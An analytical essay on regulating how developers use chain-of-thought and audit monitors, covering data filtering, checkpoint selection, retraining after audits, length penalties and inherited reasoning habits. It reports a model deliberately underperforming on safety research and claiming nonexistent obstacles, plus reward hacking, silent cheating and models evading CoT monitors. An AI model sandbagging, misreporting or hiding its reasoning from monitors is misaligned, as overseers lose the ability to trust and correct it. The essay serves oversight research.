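Developers have good reasons to remove misbehaviour from training data. Without the filter in the first example, the model would train on 95,000 additional bad episodes that the developer already knew about. A rule that required training on them would be hard to defend to anyone who cares about the model's behaviour.

Yet filtering with a monitor fits the definition of optimization pressure, whatever the developer's reason. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* classes one proposal, in which a language model reviews each attempt and decides whether to keep it, as incorporating a proxy for good behaviour into training. It treats fine-tuning on approved answers as arguably another case. In the filtering example, the 5,000 missed episodes end up in the training data whether the developer calls the process cleaning or alignment.

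Some filters unrelated to misbehaviour still affect the signal a CoT monitor reads. When DeepSeek trained R1, it discarded reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. This makes the reasoning easier to read, but it also trains the CoT to "look nice", which the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to avoid where possible. A ban on using a monitor's verdict would permit DeepSeek's filter, but a ban on selecting training samples by their reasoning would prohibit it, along with much routine data preparation.

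Whether the weights change is a good starting point for the rule, because it distinguishes filtering served answers from filtering training data. An inspector can also check it by tracing which samples entered a training run. It can't be the whole test, though, because using a monitor to choose between finished models determines which model the public gets without changing any weights.

The test also has to cover later uses of the samples. A developer may filter answers for users today and train the same model, or a different one, on the logs next year. This is a realistic concern, since Beirami and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers fine-tuned the model on best-of-n answers and that several later methods train models to imitate best-of-n directly. The deployment exemption should end when a filtered answer enters any model's training data.

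A clause for this practice could forbid using an audit monitor's verdict to choose, weight, label or rewrite samples for training any model. "Label" covers preference pairs, including those where a person makes the final decision. Cundy and Gleave point out that giving human reviewers an alarm based on a probe is equivalent to their own method. "Rewrite" covers a developer who repairs flagged samples instead of discarding them. Such rewriting is routine. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers before being trained on the revisions. If a developer rewrote only the flagged samples, those the monitor missed would enter the training data unchanged.

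Like the clauses on rewards, this one would have to cover any tool fitted to the audit monitor's verdicts. It would still let developers clean their data with a separate training monitor, which preserves most of the benefit of filtering. It is uncertain whether the audit monitor would then remain reliable. Wong and colleagues found that penalties from one judge reduced the accuracy of three others, but that was under reward pressure, and their probe results suggest that screening applies weaker pressure. The most useful experiment would be to filter with one monitor over several rounds and measure how much of the remaining misbehaviour a separate monitor still catches.

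The clause creates a difficulty when the audit monitor flags an episode that the training monitor passed, because the developer then knows about apparent misbehaviour in the data but may not remove it. One solution is to let the developer discard the entire batch or task the episode came from, which also removes unflagged cheats from the same source. This would weaken the selection but not end it, because a task on which the monitor misses every cheat would stay in the data. The exception would also need a limit on how often the developer could use it.

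Whatever filter they use, developers should keep the discarded samples and the verdict on each one. These samples contain the misbehaviour that the monitor could recognise, and deleting them makes the model appear to have behaved better than it did. Keeping them lets an inspector calculate the share removed, estimate the monitor's recall from a random review, and compare the model's behaviour before and after training.

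## Choosing checkpoints and hyperparameters by monitor results

A developer can also use a monitor to choose between whole models. Suppose a training run saves twenty checkpoints, an audit monitor scores each one, and the developer releases the one with the best score. The monitor's scores then determine which weights the public gets, even though no gradient, reward or training sample depends on the monitor. The scores have the same kind of influence when a developer uses them to set hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which engineers fix before training), to change the training recipe, or to decide to train again after a failed audit.

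Engineers often choose models by test score. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) points out that the official example for PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, tests the model after every pass through the data and keeps the best checkpoint. The developers of BERT, an early language model, restarted training several times on small tasks and kept the best result. A team could easily choose models by their audit monitor results in the same way without thinking of it as training.

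### MacDermott's argument for choosing over training

In a 2025 post that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises, Matt MacDermott argues that using a misalignment detector to choose between models is much safer than training against it. He imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, 10% of which would produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what its developers intend. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

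If the developer trained 1,000 models from randomly chosen ideas, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. So a developer who keeps trying new ideas until a model passes has a 50% chance of ending up with an aligned one. Since 18% of models pass, this takes about 5.6 training runs on average (1/0.18).

MacDermott then supposes that the developer puts the test in the loss instead. He assumes the test is easy to circumvent, so a small change to the weights would let any misaligned model that fails the test pass it while staying misaligned. Training would probably make that change, so nearly every model would pass and the share of aligned models would stay at 10%. The 50% follows arithmetically from the set-up, but the 10% is a guess about what gradient descent would do, as MacDermott acknowledges.

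He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it probably speaks French. Bob uses the same test but announces the sentence and the prize on a poster, which gives people a reason to prepare, so the first person to read it looks up the translation.

The benefit of retraining until a model passes depends heavily on how often ideas work and how well the monitor separates aligned models from misaligned ones. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, retraining raises the chance of alignment only from 1% to 2%.

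### Where the assumptions fail

The 50% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a published reply to MacDermott, calls this assumption very unrealistic. The same community produces all the ideas, and successive runs may differ only in a few hyperparameters. If alignment is hard for a reason nobody has understood, every idea on the list may fail.

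In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none do. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass either way, so the released model has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as with the penalty. The table also includes a milder case, with a 50% chance that 20% of the ideas work and a 50% chance that none do. The table gives the chance that the first model to pass is aligned, by the number of attempts it took.

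| First pass | Independent ideas | Partly linked ideas | All work or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Attempt 2 | 50% | 47% | 10% |
| Attempt 5 | 50% | 38% | 0.02% |
| Attempt 10 | 50% | 21% | Almost 0 |
| Average over all outcomes | 50% | 35% | 10% |

A pass on the first attempt is equally good evidence in all three cases, but a pass on the tenth is much weaker evidence if the ideas are linked, because nine failures suggest that none of the ideas work. An inspector who sees only the model that passed can't tell which row applies.

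Checkpoints from a single run are probably close to the case in the right-hand column. They share their data, their reward and most of their history, so if one is misaligned, its neighbours probably are too. When checkpoint 14 fails and checkpoint 15 passes, the most likely explanation is often that the test gave a wrong result for one of them.

MacDermott's developer also stops at the first model to pass, whereas developers who tune a model normally look for the highest score. Imagine that one model in 1,000 is misaligned but shows no sign of it, and so scores better than any other. A developer who releases the first model to pass has about a 0.6% chance of releasing such a model, compared with 63% for one who trains 1,000 models and releases the top scorer. Searching for the highest score favours rare extremes, whatever their cause. Fregonara and colleagues cite a test of up to 10,000 random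 seeds (the numbers that set a run's random choices) in which outliers with unusually high accuracy were easy to find, even though accuracy varied little on average.

The third assumption is that the developer learns nothing from failed attempts. MacDermott accepts that people who tune models learn from failures and use earlier scores to decide what to try next, but he still thinks the process is closer to random search than to gradient descent. A developer who understands why a model failed can drop a bad idea, but can also learn which changes satisfy the test.

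### The case for training on the test anyway

In its main argument, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* starts from the same rule of probability as MacDermott:

odds(aligned, given a pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds(aligned)

In MacDermott's example, the ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the odds before the test are 1 to 9, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. According to the reply, the training method affects both the ratio and the odds before the test. Training on the test may reduce the ratio to 1, which makes the test useless, but it may also increase the share of aligned models. If that share rose from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than with MacDermott's 50%, but a rise to only 30% would leave the developer worse off.

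The reply suggests that the share might rise if a model's values settle early in training, when it is still too weak to fool the test. Pressure from the test at that stage could push the model towards good values, which later training might preserve. Using the test only at the end would miss that opportunity. The argument is coherent, but the reply offers no experiment to show how often this happens.

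Cost is another reason to train on the test. In the reply's hypothetical, each training run costs $10 billion, so MacDermott's average of 5.6 runs would cost $56 billion. A developer who could afford only three runs would have a 55% chance of getting no model that passes. If that happened, the developer would be under pressure to release a model that had failed.

If training on the test produces a population in which 60% of the models are aligned and every model passes, the developer may have made the better choice, but an inspector learns nothing from a pass. The reply accepts that developers who want to measure alignment should keep the test out of training. It recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to identify bad training ideas, which it says is better than resampling until a model passes. If auditors relied on the monitor used in those runs, a ban on acting on its results would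 forbid this approach too.

### How much information a choice carries

One way to compare selection with training is to count the bits of information that pass from the monitor to the model. If a developer trains K models before seeing any scores and then picks one, the choice has K possible outcomes and so conveys at most log₂ K bits. That is about 4.3 bits for 20 models and about 10 for 1,000. A reward based on a pass/fail verdict can convey up to one bit per attempt at a task, or up to a million bits over a million attempts.

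A theorem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows why the limit helps. The paper studies test sets, called holdouts, that analysts reuse. Suppose a randomly drawn test set has at most a probability β of misleading the analyst about any choice fixed in advance. If the analyst instead chooses after receiving k bits of information about the test set, the probability is at most 2ᵏβ.

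For example, an inspector might draw test prompts at random, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that they make any given bad model look good. If the developer picks among 20 models by their scores, the chance of picking a bad model that looks good is at most 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. With 1,000 models, it is at most 10%. But MacDermott's test passes 10% of misaligned models, so with 20 models the bound is 200%, which guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only for a test that would almost never be wrong about a model chosen without using its scores.

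As with the KL divergence for filtering, the number of bits doesn't determine the harm. Ten bits are enough to pick out the one model in 1,024 that hides its misbehaviour perfectly, but choosing among 1,024 nearly identical models can also use ten bits and make no important difference. A single bit can be enough to stop a dangerous release, or to make a developer replace an honest model that set off a false alarm with a dishonest one that didn't.

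### Why repeated queries are worse

The log₂ K limit no longer holds once the developer uses one model's score to design the next, because each score then adds information. A misbehaviour rate reported to a tenth of a percentage point has 1,001 possible values, so each report can convey about 10 bits, and twenty can convey about 200.

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) contrasts an experimenter who designs all the models before touching the test set with one who sees each result before designing the next model. With t models fixed in advance and N test examples, the highest score exceeds that model's true accuracy by on the order of √((ln t)/N). According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), an experimenter who adapts can raise the i-th model's test accuracy by on the order of √(i/N). For 100 models and 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, that is about 7 percentage points for the fixed design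 and 32 for the adaptive one.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the effect on 20,000 examples with random labels and 10,000 random attributes each, so there was nothing to learn. They put half the examples in a training set and half in a holdout. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its measured accuracy on the holdout was over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Each attribute had only a tiny chance correlation with the label, but these correlations added up in the holdout because the analyst had used it to select the attributes.

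The same could happen if a developer tried hundreds of small changes to a training recipe and combined every one that slightly improved the audit score. The final score would include the luck accumulated from each change.

This theory covers only the error that comes from which examples happen to be in the test. An inspector who ran the same monitor on new prompts would detect that error but not the monitor's blind spots. The bounds for reused test sets therefore understate the possible error when applied to audits.

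### What happens in practice

Researchers have reused test sets heavily with less damage than the theory allows. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that hundreds of published results used the same 50,000 ImageNet test images, yet the best models did well on newly collected images. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* reports that a study of about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, also found little sign of substantial overfitting. But some of this protection comes from having many possible labels, and a monitor that only decides whether a model misbehaved has two, so it would get less of this protection.

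Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models on five standard tasks, with 30 settings per trial, and compared choosing the setting on the test set with choosing it on separate validation data. The two methods tied in 48% of trials on CIFAR-10, an image task, and 13% on MRPC, a language task, and when they tied they had usually picked the same setting. Choosing on the test set inflated scores, but in 20 of 24 combinations of model and task the average inflation was smaller than the normal variation between runs. When the researchers instead trained the models on the test data, accuracy reached 98.9–100%. This supports MacDermott's claim that choosing with a test applies much less optimization pressure than training on it.

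The risk varies between tuning runs, however. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed several large collections of runs. After runs where tuning had little to offer were excluded, about 60% of the rest lost nothing by following the validation score. In about 10%, the setting with the best validation score did worse on new data than the one the developer started with. The risk was especially high with small datasets. This matters for audits because serious misbehaviour is rare, and an inspector may have only a few dozen clear examples of it.

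Schneider and colleagues also describe an experiment comparing random search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses past scores to decide what to try next. Bayesian optimisation found slightly better models, but its validation scores were also more inflated. Larger validation sets reduced the inflation from picking the highest-scoring model, but the inflation from adapting to past scores could persist.

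None of these experiments used a monitor for misbehaviour. An image classifier that scores well by luck is slightly less accurate than it looks, but a model that passes an audit by luck may be dangerous. The experiments are better evidence for allowing a few rounds of selection than for allowing hundreds.

### Retraining after a failed audit

A clause that barred developers from acting on audit results would prevent them from fixing the problems an audit found. They could still cancel the model, but they couldn't use what they had learned to train a better one. Few inspectors would want that, and developers would have good reason to avoid audits.

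*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, proposes a safety strategy centered on acting on audit results. Developers audit a model at several points during fine-tuning, using many methods at once. If they see a warning sign, they look for its approximate cause, return to an earlier point in training, change the process and try again. They stop when no warning signs remain, or change plans if the model keeps failing in the same way. As an early example, Bowman says Anthropic found reward hacking on coding tasks when it tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, and partly reduced it by adjusting fine-tuning.

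Bowman accepts that each pass through this loop applies "a bit of selection pressure against our bumpers". He thinks developers could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much damage if they had excellent versions of all his proposed tests. If they had only two or three tests and some bad luck, a handful of repetitions could be too many. He adds that it would be hard to be confident in the higher figure, and he gives no experimental evidence for either figure.

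Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise says that one benefit of detecting misalignment is that developers can test remedies by iterating, or even training, against the detector. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog asks whether iterating really differs from optimising.

Using monitor results can put optimization pressure on a model, depending on what the developer does with them. Bowman describes a fault that persisted through substantial safety training until a colleague noticed that the team had forgotten to include a dataset prepared in advance. He attributed the problem at least partly to a typo in a configuration file. The audit prompted the team to look, but the team didn't use it to choose the remedy, and would have wanted to include the missing data whether or not it improved the score. By contrast, a team that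 tries fifteen data mixtures and keeps the one that passes is using the monitor to choose, and may never learn why that mixture passed.

A clause could let a team repair a model in response to an audit verdict but not use verdicts to choose between repairs. However, a series of repairs can turn into such a choice. If a team tries a new fix after each failed audit, then after fifteen failures it is searching for a pass, even if it had a plausible reason for each change. The clause would therefore need to limit repeated attempts or require a final check unaffected by them.

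### Four ways to limit the damage

The inspector could withhold scores and say only whether a model passed. If a developer submits up to 20 models one at a time and stops at the first pass, there are only 21 possible outcomes, or 4.4 bits instead of 200. If the developer gets a verdict on all 20, there are about a million possible patterns of verdicts, or 20 bits. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate algorithm limits these patterns by refusing to answer after a set number of failures. With a limit of three failures, only 1,351 patterns remain, or about 10 bits.

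A bare "fail" doesn't help a developer find the cause. A developer who can't see what went wrong is more likely to make random changes until something passes, and that kind of search rewards evasion the most. A written explanation lets the developer fix the actual problem, but a single page can carry thousands of bits of information.

Dwork and colleagues' other algorithm, Thresholdout, could be the model for a compromise. It compares a result on the analyst's own data with the result on the holdout. If the two are close, it confirms only that they are close. If they differ, it returns the holdout's figure with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. In the experiment with random labels, this prevented the overfitting. Similarly, a developer could report the misbehaviour rate that its own training monitor found, and the inspector could say whether the audit monitor's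 rate is roughly the same. The developer could then diagnose problems with its own monitor. The mathematical guarantee would still cover only errors due to chance in the sample, not blind spots that both monitors share.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes limits on the precision of answers and the rate of resubmission as "poorly understood heuristics" for running machine-learning competitions. It proposes instead a leaderboard that updates a team's score only when a new submission beats its previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so teams learn nothing from small lucky gains. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that this method withstands many submissions but is weaker when one participant holds many accounts, because the test data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

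Audits have the same weakness. A cap of three submissions per model would barely limit testing if every checkpoint, model size or product version counted as a new model. The inspector should count together all of a developer's submissions from the same training effort, including those made by subsidiaries and contractors. The cap also works only if the inspector alone can run the monitor. If the developer's own safety team runs it, as OpenAI's does with its probes and CoT monitors, engineers can test models against it as often as they like before the official test.

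The inspector could keep one monitor in reserve and use it only on the model the developer intends to release. In MacDermott's example, a second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%. If either all the ideas work or none do, it would raise the chance from 10% to 50%. If the second monitor had the same blind spots as the first, it would add nothing, so the benefit depends on how different the two are.

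Bowman also recommends this and notes that introducing new checks late becomes more desirable as the number of iterations grows. But once a developer learns that a model failed the reserved monitor and trains another model, that monitor has begun to influence training. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, advises people who run a series of benchmark contests to keep several test sets and demote the old one to a validation set after each round. Inspectors could do the same and release each used monitor to developers for diagnosis, but their supply would be limited because building a new monitor for deception is much harder than collecting another set of labelled images.

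**Disclosure of every attempt.** The developer could list every model, checkpoint and setting it tested with the audit monitor, the results, and the changes it made afterwards. This doesn't reduce the pressure, but it lets the inspector judge how strong the evidence from a pass is. In the partly linked case, a pass on the tenth attempt means a 21% chance of alignment instead of 50%. Fregonara and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers who tune on the test set report it openly. However, the list may be incomplete, because an engineer may glance at a dashboard and change a setting without recording why.

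| Method | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail answers | Less information per test | Blind search for a pass |
| Cap on submissions | Fewer tests | Private use of the same monitor |
| Fresh monitor | A final verdict that selection hasn't affected | Shared blind spots; a limited supply |
| Disclosure | A fairer reading of a pass | Unrecorded decisions |

The fresh monitor is the most valuable of these because it can show whether earlier selection went wrong. Disclosure requires the least effort and helps the inspector decide how strict the final check should be. The other two matter mainly when fresh monitors are scarce.

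Together they suggest a narrower clause than a ban on acting on audit results. A developer could use an audit monitor's verdict to stop, reject or investigate a model, but not to rank checkpoints, hyperparameters or training recipes. This would forbid an automated search that optimises for the audit score, but would allow the developer to restore the missing dataset. The clause should also require the developer to name the release candidate before the audit, so that it can't reject checkpoints one by one until a neighbouring one passes. If the candidate fails, the next one should come from training that addresses a stated cause, and the developer should log it as a further attempt.

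## Indirect pressure and where it becomes too diffuse to regulate

When engineers restore a missing dataset because a model failed an audit, the monitor's verdict affects the next model through the engineers' judgement. Many influences on a model's reasoning are less direct. A developer can change what a model writes by training on its answers, penalizing length or training it on another model's text, often without running a monitor at all. When the influence is remote enough from the monitor, a prohibition stops making sense because the developer has done nothing that a rule could describe as using a verdict.

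Three tests help to locate that point:

- Verdict: does a monitor's verdict enter the process at all?
- Record: can an inspector identify the decision that used the verdict, and can the developer log it?
- Difference: would the model differ measurably without it?

Even when training uses no monitor verdict, an inspector can apply the record and difference tests to whatever decision changed the model's reasoning, such as the decision to penalise length.

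### Repairing the environments that a monitor flagged

The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* reports that engineers on OpenAI's 2025 coding agent project had to manually close the loopholes behind the two widespread hacks. The monitor's score was never part of the reward, but it determined which environments the engineers fixed.

Repairing a faulty environment puts much less pressure on an agent's reasoning than penalizing flagged attempts does, because the repair applies to every attempt. Suppose an agent makes 64 attempts in such an environment, cheats in all of them, and has a 5% chance of mentioning the cheat in its reasoning each time. A monitor that catches every mention has a 96% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of flagging at least one attempt. Once the engineers close the loophole, cheating earns no reward, whether or not the agent mentions it. Penalizing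 only the flagged attempts would have left about 95% of the cheats rewarded.

The engineers are likely to miss a faulty environment only if the agent almost never mentions the cheat there. If the agent mentions it in 0.1% of attempts, the environment has a 6% chance of being flagged. The environments left unrepaired are therefore those where the agent cheats silently, and further training in them reinforces silent cheating. This is the slight evolutionary pressure that OpenAI's researchers acknowledged. It would grow if engineers went through many rounds of repair and relied only on these flags to find faults.

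OpenAI now routinely uses monitor results in decisions of this kind. Its *How we measure alignment* describes how staff track misalignment flags across the steps of reinforcement learning to investigate how training contributes to bad behaviour, and to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, warned that misalignment might become harder to detect "as we cut down on visible forms of it". OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported nonexistent obstacles when it worked on safety research. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. Most of the original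 sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and Williams saw no evidence of strategy. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The report does not tie Astra's behaviour to environment repair.

Environment repair passes the verdict test. It also passes the record test, because an engineer can link each code change to the flag that prompted it. The difference test is harder to apply because closing a loophole is supposed to change the model, so comparing runs with and without the repair would mostly show the intended effect. A fairer experiment would close the same number of loopholes in both runs, using the monitor's flags to find them in one and random inspection in the other.

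A ban on repairing loopholes in training environments would force developers to keep training on loopholes they knew about. The clause should permit repairs and require developers to log them. It should also require engineers to inspect a random sample of the environments that the monitor passed, since any cheating it missed would be there.

### Ratings from users who saw a summary

Some products show users a summary of the model's reasoning beside the answer. If the developer trains on users' ratings, the reasoning can affect the reward through the summary.

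Suppose 20% of a model's transcripts contain an admission, in both the reasoning and the summary, that the answer is a guess. Users approve 40% of those answers and 70% of the rest. If the developer fine-tunes the model on the approved transcripts, including the reasoning, the share with an admission falls to 12.5%. After three such rounds, it is about 4.5%, though the model may be guessing as often as before.

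This route involves no monitor, and the users aren't looking for misbehaviour, so it fails the verdict test. It resembles the accidental exposure of reasoning to graders, except that the graders are people. OpenAI's September 2026 guideline covers only automated graders, so it would not apply here.

The developer can easily record which raters saw a summary. It can also measure the summary's effect by hiding it from a random half of the raters and comparing the ratings. A clause on exposure should therefore cover human ratings used in training. Developers could still show summaries to customers, as long as they collected their training ratings from people who saw only the answer.

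### Training on answers alone

Even if no grader or rater sees any part of the reasoning, rewards for the answer can change it. Researchers call this feedback spillover. Let x be the task, c the reasoning and a the answer. The model writes the reasoning first, so the probability of a whole attempt is π(c | x) π(a | x, c). If the reward R depends only on the task and the answer, the policy gradient averages

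R(x, a) [∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(a | x, c)]

The term ∇ log π(c | x) makes reasoning more likely when the answer that follows it earns a good reward. Suppose a grader gives confident answers 1 and hesitant ones 0. When the model admits in its reasoning that it is guessing, its answer sounds confident 20% of the time, compared with 90% when it leaves the admission out. Reasoning with the admission therefore earns 0.2 on average and reasoning without it earns 0.9, so training favours leaving it out, even though the grader never sees the reasoning.

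The other term also changes the reasoning, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer. A model that learns to avoid a topic in its answers may start to avoid it in its reasoning. A developer could drop the ∇ log π(c | x) term for a particular grader, so that its rewards directly reinforce only the answer. The grader would still influence the reasoning through the shared weights, and the model would no longer learn from that grader how to reason better.

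The equation for detecting accidental grading, R(x, c, a) = R(x, c′, a), holds throughout this example, so an inspector who swapped the reasoning and checked the reward would find nothing wrong. Hiding the reasoning from the grader is still worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays informative.

A comparison by Google suggests that the effect of indirect pressure can be small. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small training run that exposed the model's thoughts to training pressure. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks carried out silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the thoughts hidden, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the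 start.

Spillover therefore had no visible effect on that measure, but Google compared only two small runs. The result might also differ if the grader punished signs of hacking in the answer, because training would then push the model to leave them out of its answers, and that habit could extend to its reasoning.

An experiment at Anthropic was less reassuring. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched hints in the questions. The models often invented false justifications for their choices and didn't record that they had followed the hint. This training doesn't fully explain such omissions. In a separate test of existing models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

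The clause on rewards already covers output training in which an audit monitor reads the answers and its score enters the reward. Other output training fails the verdict test, because ordinary graders give no verdict on misbehaviour. It passes the record test, but that test isn't useful here because the logs would list almost every reward in the run. Banning output training because of its side effects would end reinforcement learning as developers practise it.

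### Length penalties

A developer who wants cheaper or faster answers can subtract a small amount from the reward for each token of reasoning. The model then has an incentive to drop any text whose penalty outweighs its contribution to success.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, so a 40-token sentence lowers the reward by 0.004. If the sentence works out a step that raises the chance of a correct answer by five percentage points, it adds 0.05 to the expected reward, and the model should keep it. A 40-token sentence that states why the model chose a dishonest method may be the one an inspector most needs, but it doesn't make a correct answer more likely, so the penalty favours removing it.

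The available evidence is consistent with this. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically more monitorable. One of the three models with reduced monitorability in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) had been trained to compress its reasoning. Neither finding shows how much a given penalty reduces monitorability, since hard tasks also produce longer reasoning and compression can take other forms.

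According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI has found that a relatively small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation. For a company that handles millions of requests, that would mean higher costs and slower responses.

A length penalty fails the verdict test because it only counts tokens and involves no judgement. It does well on the other two tests. The coefficient is a line in a configuration file, and the developer can train two small models, with and without the penalty, and compare how much misbehaviour a monitor catches in each. If the developer sets the coefficient using audit results, the penalty does depend on a verdict, and the restriction on choosing hyperparameters with an audit monitor applies.

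### Text written by earlier models

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. If an earlier model has learned to leave certain thoughts out of its reasoning, a later model can learn to do the same by imitation. This is the concern about Claude Mythos Preview's training on older Claude transcripts.

Suppose a teacher model admitted a bad motive in 4% of the relevant transcripts before it was trained against a monitor, and in 1% afterward. A student model trained to copy the later transcripts starts at about 1%. The student's developer may have used no monitor, in which case an inspector who searched the student's training logs would find no training against one. If the teacher belongs to another company, or its text came from the open web, the student's developer may not know how the teacher was trained.

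Fine-tuning can also give a model more control over what appears in its reasoning. CoT controllability is the ability to follow instructions about how to write the chain of thought, such as writing it in capital letters. METR (2026) fine-tuned reasoning models and tested them on CoTControl, a benchmark for this ability. Average controllability rose by 5.9%, or by 5.0% after METR removed an instruction type that closely resembled one in ReasonIF, a similar benchmark. METR cautions that it has not shown the increase makes the models less monitorable, and that the effect on agents or longer conversations is unclear.

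Whether inheritance passes the verdict test depends on how far back the inspector looks, because a verdict may have entered the process several models ago. A drafter could limit the prohibition to cases where the developer knows, or has records showing, that the teacher was trained against an audit monitor now used on the student. This would stop a company from training a throwaway teacher against the monitor and copying its habits into the released model. Without such knowledge or records, there is no identifiable decision to prohibit.

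### OpenAI's November study

The broadest evidence on these remote influences comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026. The researchers studied pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Their two proxies for monitorability were CoT controllability and no-CoT capability, which is how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning.

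Each proxy corresponds to a way monitoring can fail. If a model can complete a harmful task without written reasoning, a CoT monitor may have nothing to read. If the model needs written reasoning but can control what it writes, it may omit the incriminating parts.

Pretraining and architecture affected how much models could do without a chain of thought. Base models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, could do more, as could models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale up to more intelligent systems.

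The link with perplexity is awkward for a regulator because lower perplexity is the main aim of pretraining. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main evaluation set was about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that produced important mathematical results. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that base models with lower perplexity lead to models with more no-CoT ability, and asks every frontier company to publish how the two are related in its own models.

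Developers have more choice over architecture. Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that passes information through some layers more than once before the model produces the next token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers while using less memory. The extra processing leaves no written trace. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told critics that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

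OpenAI's researchers call both measures "imperfect proxies". A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can write in capitals on request may not be able to hide a plan. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring in some of the tests.

The results on reinforcement learning also seem to depend on the model generation. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability was higher in larger models but fell with longer reasoning and additional post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. By November, its researchers had found that reinforcement learning could raise controllability. A rule based on the March result would have treated more reinforcement learning as harmless or even helpful for monitoring.

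### Monitors that fail although nobody trained against them

Probes can lose their accuracy in the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on their Python task that encouraged copying the expected answer, using ordinary reinforcement learning with no probe score in the reward. After this training, the AUC of deception probes that they had fitted to other kinds of data fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66.

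A probe with an AUC of 0.38 scores the deceptive answer lower than the honest one 62% of the time. This may be because the models had come to represent copying the answer as honest. The share of responses that called the practice acceptable rose from 10–40% before training to 45–65% afterwards.

A new probe fitted to examples from the task itself still detected the copying with an AUC of 1.00. The activations therefore still contained information about the copying, but the general deception probe measured the wrong direction. An auditor would need labelled examples of this particular cheat to recover that information.

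Astra is the most important case of a chain-of-thought monitor becoming less effective. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. According to The Stack, Astra often wrote shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needs, and more often wrote almost none. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra successfully controlled its reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

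Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model completed 20% of the tasks, Astra would complete about 68%.

OpenAI notes that its findings on evasion come largely from tests that instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they don't mean that the model regularly hides misbehaviour from its users. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and OpenAI saw no sign that it could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. But the decline has continued. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version is better at evading CoT monitoring in some tests.

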